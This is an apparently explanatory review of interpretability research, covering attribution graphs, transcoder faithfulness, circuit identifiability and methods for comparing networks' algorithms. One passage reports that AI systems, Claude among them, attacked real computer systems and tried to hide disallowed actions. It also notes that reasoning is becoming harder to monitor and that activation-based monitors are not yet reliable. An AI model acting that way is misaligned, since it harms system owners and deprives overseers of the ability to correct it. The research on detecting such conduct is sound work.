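For the most direct test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. On the original Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers choose how strongly to activate the new features. Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger activation.

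*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model. The swap from Texas to California is better evidence than the graph because Haiku itself produces the resulting answer.

### How much the interventions test

Some of the other results were bound to agree with the graph. To suppress a feature, the researchers choose a range of layers and fix the MLP outputs there at values computed in advance. With attention patterns also fixed, the direct effect on any feature that takes input from those layers follows from the same weights that produced the graph's arrows. If "Dallas" has a direct arrow to "Texas", we may learn nothing new from a fall in "Texas". The informative results are the effects further along the chain, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the model's answer.

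They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Other choices made success easier. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they set it to negative multiples of its normal value, which may take the model outside its natural distribution. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

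An arithmetic example shows how coarse the agreement can be. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the total. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports separate paths but not this account of how the last digit changes.

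### Measured agreement

Without error terms or fixed attention patterns, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions don't inflate this figure. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had almost twice the reconstruction error.

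They also measured how much of a graph's influence on the answer comes from error terms. In one graph for the 18-layer model, they could trace 61% of the influence back through features to the words of the prompt. With separate transcoders for each layer, the share was 37%.

To test the arrows, the researchers switched off each feature in turn in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the changes in later features. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72, where 1 means both rank the pairs of features in the same order. This is good evidence that the graphs can identify important connections. But the measure ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and compares the order of the effects instead of their sizes.

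In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on each model's activations. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, their directions gradually diverged and their sizes diverged drastically. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed scaling factors caused much of the error in size.

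Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but on this test the directions of their effects were, if anything, slightly less accurate, and the sizes were worse. Closer agreement between activations therefore didn't bring closer agreement between the steps that produce them. Short connections in a graph are also more reliable than long chains.

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

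The failures have several causes. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused. Other graphs fail because they take attention patterns as given. In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph connects the answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show why the model attended to that option.

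### Matching outputs with different steps

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can give the right outputs by the wrong method. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons per number, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and adds the results. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly this method.

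Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training examples. The transcoder now learned an additional feature for that list. A simple version of such a feature is

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

which adds f to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list, f is 1, so this feature alone gives the right answer, where the original method needs three active units. The penalty on active features rewards this shortcut, although the original layer treats the list like any other.

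The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original layer's first three outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1. The memorised feature on its own gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because it changes all three numbers together.

To fix this, Olah proposes comparing Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, changing the first number affects only the first output, but with the memorised feature it affects three outputs. Adding a penalty for this difference removed the memorised feature, although the ordinary features for those three numbers remained slightly mixed. Computing complete Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so the training compares the effects of small random changes instead.

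Olah presents this as a preliminary idea. A transcoder could evade the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. In a real model, neurons also serve several features at once, which blurs the Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. Suppose layer 1 writes a 1 into the residual stream when it reads "Copenhagen", and layer 2 reads that 1 and writes another. A single cross-layer feature can read the word at layer 1 and supply both outputs. The reconstruction is perfect, and the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. But if we erase the first 1 before layer 2 reads it, the original layer 2 writes nothing, while the replacement still supplies the second 1.

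Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 18-layer model. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven consecutive "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other, so it is unfaithful if the original model contains that loop.

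*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on LessWrong, argues that training pushes these transcoders towards such errors. A commenter suggested testing them on inputs unlike their training data, where a wrong method is more likely to fail. The reply was that a faithful replacement should indeed behave like the original on such inputs, but two different circuits can also behave the same on every new input.

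### Tests and improvements since the first graphs

Some later replacements match the original model's outputs far more often. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 50%, because the models and prompts differ and the earlier test left out high-confidence predictions. The paper uses the result to rule out a poor replacement as the reason one kind of circuit was absent from the small model, but agreement on tokens can only make that explanation less likely.

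*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the output test to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images. It replaces all 32 MLPs at once, without error terms, and compares the resulting images with the original model's on 512 prompts. Errors can therefore accumulate, which a local replacement model prevents.

Researchers at Anthropic have also begun to explain the attention patterns that the graphs take as given. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

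An attention head compares features at the current position with features at earlier ones. Goel and colleagues found that "refusal" features at the current position combined with "harm detection" features at earlier positions to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. As in the Dallas example, the strongest evidence is a change in the original model's behaviour. Here it concerns how attention is computed, which the first attribution graphs could not show.

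An attribution graph covers only one prompt. The weights between features could in principle describe the model on all prompts, but many are misleading because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, so a large weight is not enough to show that one feature affects another. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to study such weights directly. They scored each weight by how much it changes the model's outputs and whether it helps or harms performance.

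The method has spread beyond Anthropic, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and producing attribution graphs. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use these graphs to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They build a compact graph for each sentence of the reasoning, compare the sequence of graphs with the model's representations of the sentences, and treat a large difference as a sign that it doesn't. This outperformed the competing methods on four data sets, so the graphs carry useful information even if they are imperfect accounts of the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the fidelity of such stand-in networks among the field's open problems.

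### Moving away from complete accounts

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called circuit tracing a stepping stone and doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best long-term tool. Later that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to AI safety.

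Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Its long-term aim had been to break models down into readable components and explain fully how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of detail. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving.

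Lindsey's other reasons concern current models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what caused this behaviour. Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to such causes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

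The team's newer tools include the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at that layer. Each map is an average over many token positions, some of which add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that give poor readings, so it more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. On the Dallas prompt, such a lens might reveal "Texas", but it would not show which features produced "Texas" or how the model got from there to "Austin".

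## Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

More than one candidate explanation can pass all the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens, using networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation.

### One small network, many explanations

Their main example is a network that computes XOR. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in the two ways that researchers normally use:

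- Where-then-what: find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then work out what its neurons compute.
- What-then-where: choose an algorithm, then look for activations that behave like its variables when swapped.

Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that solve the task and, on average, 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations. That makes about 45,500 explanations of a network that computes a very simple function. Starting from algorithms, they found 159 mappings onto the network that passed the swap test. Several algorithms fitted the network, sometimes in more than one place. The ambiguity persisted with larger networks, training on several tasks at once, and handwritten digits.

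One circuit can have several readings. For example, a network with two hidden neurons, h1 = max(0, A + B) and h2 = max(0, A + B − 1), and the output h1 − 2 × h2 computes XOR correctly for all four inputs. If we read h1 as "A or B" and h2 as "A and B", the last step could be either "h1 and not h2" or "exactly one of h1 and h2". These differ only when "A and B" is true and "A or B" is false, which no input can produce.

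A swap can produce it by copying h2 from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0). The output is then −2, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so "h1 and not h2" is the better reading. Swaps can therefore eliminate some explanations, but the 159 mappings had already passed such a test.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. The first is that if an explanation is supposed to tell us how the network really works, there should be only one, so the field needs stricter criteria. One proposal is to require several independent kinds of evidence for the same explanation. The second, more pragmatic response is that several explanations may be acceptable if they all let us predict and control the network equally well.

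The pragmatic standard is stricter than it may seem, because the two readings of the XOR network were equally good only until the swap. But some explanations may give the same results in every test we can run, and a person who wants to know which steps the network takes would still have to choose between them. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* continues this work by studying when a network contains several equivalent circuits.

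For some purposes we don't need to decide which algorithm a network uses. If a small network and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers can study the small one instead. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm.

### Why one similarity score is not enough

The obvious test is to run both networks on the same inputs and measure how well the activations of one predict those of the other. Three small networks that each receive two numbers, x1 and x2, show what can go wrong:

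| Network | Stores | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| P | x1 | x1 |
| Q | x1 and x2 | x1 |
| R | x1 and x2 | x2 |

P and Q always give the same output, but P's activations don't determine Q's, because P discards x2. Q and R have identical activations but give different outputs.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that this problem is general. They studied networks that multiply the input by one table of weights, W1, and the result by another, W2. For any invertible matrix M, changing W1 to M × W1 and W2 to W2 × M⁻¹ leaves every output the same but can greatly change the hidden activations. When they compared many such networks, the linear prediction scores averaged slightly higher for networks that computed the same function. The scores depended more on whether the networks also stored irrelevant information, as Q does.

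They found similar freedom in a standard non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits. They altered it until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer on any training image.

Braun and colleagues suggest a reason why trained networks don't normally have arbitrary patterns in their activations. In the linear networks they study, the solutions that best tolerate random changes to the weights must all represent the inputs with the same pattern of similarities. Good performance on new inputs doesn't require this. Two trained networks may therefore have similar activations because training favoured robust solutions, rather than because they share an algorithm.

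The choice of measure adds more uncertainty. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) points out that different similarity measures often give conflicting results. A single score is also hard to interpret, because we don't know what score two networks with the same algorithm should get.

### Comparing families of networks

Sun and Toneva get a yardstick by making many variants of each network that should all keep its algorithm. If two networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should be no easier to tell from the other network's variants than from its own siblings. Each round of the test works as follows:

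1. Make two variants of network 1 and two of network 2.
2. Record the activations of all four on the same inputs.
3. Check whether a variant of network 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of network 2.
4. Do the same for a variant of network 2.

The distance between two variants is the larger of two errors:

distance = max(smallest ‖A H₁ − H₂‖, smallest ‖H₁ − B H₂‖)

H₁ and H₂ contain the recorded activations from all layers. A and B are linear maps that never lengthen a vector, chosen to minimize each error. Because the distance uses the larger error, P and Q count as far apart even though Q's activations predict P's perfectly.

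If p₁ is the share of rounds in which the sibling wins for network 1, and p₂ is the same share for network 2, the score is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

| Case | p₁ | p₂ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings are nearly always closer | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Siblings are closer about half the time | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| One family is compact and the other scattered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose the variants of network 1 are all at one point, and each variant of network 2 is 10 units from that point, in a direction at right angles to the others. Any two variants of network 2 are then about 14 units apart, so they are closer to network 1's variants than to each other. The two families are easy to tell apart, but the score is a perfect 1. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would expose such cases.

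Comparing activations can reveal differences that tests of outputs miss, as with insertion sort and bubble sort. Sun and Toneva also prove a limit on how much the activations of two networks can differ if their algorithms are close:

distance between activations ≤ ε(L + 1) + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here ε is the distance between the two sets of possible implementations, and L measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the recorded activations. Δ is the largest difference between the networks' outputs. δ₁ and δ₂ are upper limits on the errors when a linear map translates between any recorded layer and the output. If L is 2 and the last three terms add to 0.2, a distance of 0.9 means ε is at least 0.23, so the algorithms cannot be the same.

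This bound will be weak in many networks. In the hand-built two-pair network, for instance, no linear rule can read the answer from the first hidden layer, because the network hasn't compared the pairs yet. That makes δ large, so the bound allows almost any difference. The opposite inference, from similar activations to similar algorithms, also requires that implementations of the same algorithm don't differ much from one another.

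### Networks whose algorithm is known

To check such a method, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns readable programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformer weights. Operations on a single position become MLPs, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

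One program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For the list 30, 10, 20, the first attention layer and MLP count how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0, 1. The second attention layer moves each number to the place given by its count, giving 10, 20, 30. The compiler gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, so a researcher can see where each intermediate result is.

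This tidiness makes compiled transformers unlike trained ones, since most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions while penalizing changes to any layer's output. The compressed sorting model was almost always right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It seemed to store each target position as a single number, whereas the original has a separate coordinate for every possible position. The program therefore no longer described the model exactly.

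*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a new transformer to behave like the compiled one under swaps. The earlier version of this training, which Geiger and colleagues had also used on BERT, swaps only the parts assigned to a variable of the algorithm, so it can miss interference from the other parts. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the assigned part of the network computes it correctly. Two unassigned parts could also add x and −x to the output. These cancel whenever we swap only the assigned part. But if x is 1 and we replace the first unassigned part's value with its value from a run where x is 5, the output changes from 5 to 9.

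Gupta and colleagues use a stricter training method that also swaps the spare parts and penalises any change in the answer. They trained each network until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. Of their 86 transformers, 85 come from compiled programs and one follows a simplified circuit for naming the person who receives an object. The weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. But swapping the spare parts leaves the answer unchanged only on inputs like those in the task, so the networks may not follow the known algorithm on other inputs.

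### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva used this training to calibrate their score. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates. With lists of three numbers, one algorithm of each kind works like this:

| Algorithm | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
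|---|---|---|
| Sort the list and check that all the gaps are equal | Gaps 1, 1: yes | Gaps 1, 0: no |
| Count the smaller numbers for each one and look for repeats | Counts 2, 0, 1: yes | Counts 0, 1, 1: no |

They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it. The variants had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and between 32 and 2,048 numbers at each position. All 600 networks were right on at least 96% of lists.

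Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity. They must if both families come from the same pool, because it is then arbitrary which variants count as siblings. The low scores are more informative. The average was 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a duplicate-finding one, and 0.43 within the sorting group. Sun and Toneva suggest that the score can also measure partial similarity, since the four sorting algorithms share their first step. If the 0.43 includes comparisons of each algorithm with itself, which score near 1, different sorting algorithms average only about 0.24.

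These are good results under favourable conditions. The algorithms were known, and the training forced every variant to keep its own.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

For a test on existing language models, Sun and Toneva chose indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of different sizes share a different one. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters.

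Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering only attention heads outside the known circuit. For a sentence where John gives something to Mary, they replaced the output of those heads with the output the heads produce when the names are swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families of variants, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other.

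This agrees with the earlier findings, and Sun and Toneva conclude that people can study Pythia-160M to understand how Pythia-2.8B does the task. But the models in each family also share their training text and basic design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Two pairings across the families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, also scored higher than expected, for unclear reasons. A high average could also come partly from the flaw in the formula, if one model's variants are much more scattered than another's.

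The networks that Li, Guo and Andreas trained to track shuffled objects would make a harder test. Some learned different algorithms even though only the order of their training data differed, so if a score separated these networks, differences in design or training text could not be the reason.

Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2. In one, the prompt gives examples such as "tree: noun" and "run: verb", and the model has to name the part of speech of a new word. In the other, it predicts the next token in 100 sentences from the web. They expected the two tasks to be most alike where the next token depends mainly on grammar.

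Congruity with the part-of-speech task was 0.48 over all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks, and for sentence-ending punctuation. Other punctuation differed only slightly from the average. The pattern fits the prediction, but Sun and Toneva chose the groups by rule of thumb, and nobody has an independent account of the algorithm behind either task, so the result is best treated as a lead for further work.

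### Which parts may change?

The score depends on which variants we allow. If we alter nothing, all the variants of a network are identical, so they always match each other better than they match a network with different activations, and any two networks with different activations score 0. If we allow every change that preserves the answers, all networks that solve the task belong to one large family, and the test can no longer distinguish their algorithms. Sun and Toneva accept this and think the choice of permitted changes determines the level of detail at which the test compares algorithms.

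They also prove that some choice of level of detail is unavoidable. For any two networks that give the same answers, a third network can run both side by side and average their outputs. Each of the original networks is then a valid simplified description of the third, whatever algorithms they use. Without a fixed level of detail, two networks therefore count as using the same algorithm whenever they give the same answers. This result resembles the theorem that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

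The method also needs more prior knowledge than its aim suggests. Sun and Toneva knew which heads they could alter in GPT-2 and Pythia because other researchers had already worked out the circuits. For a new task, they propose testing each part separately and altering those whose removal makes no difference, which is easier than finding a complete circuit. But if each of two heads can compensate for the loss of the other, a researcher could wrongly classify both as irrelevant.

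### Moving activations from one network to another

We can also compare two networks by their behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns linear maps that carry activations from one trained network into another, in both directions, and measures whether the receiving network then behaves as it should. The number of maps grows with the number of networks instead of the number of pairs, so it is practical to compare many networks at once.

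Like a swap within one network, transferring activations between networks tests whether the receiving network can use the information. The researcher doesn't have to name an algorithm or list the parts that may change. But success at one layer doesn't show that the networks reached that state in the same way. A network that uses insertion sort and one that uses bubble sort both hold the sorted list at the end, so a transfer there should succeed. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to transfer activations from earlier passes, when the two lists are still in different orders.
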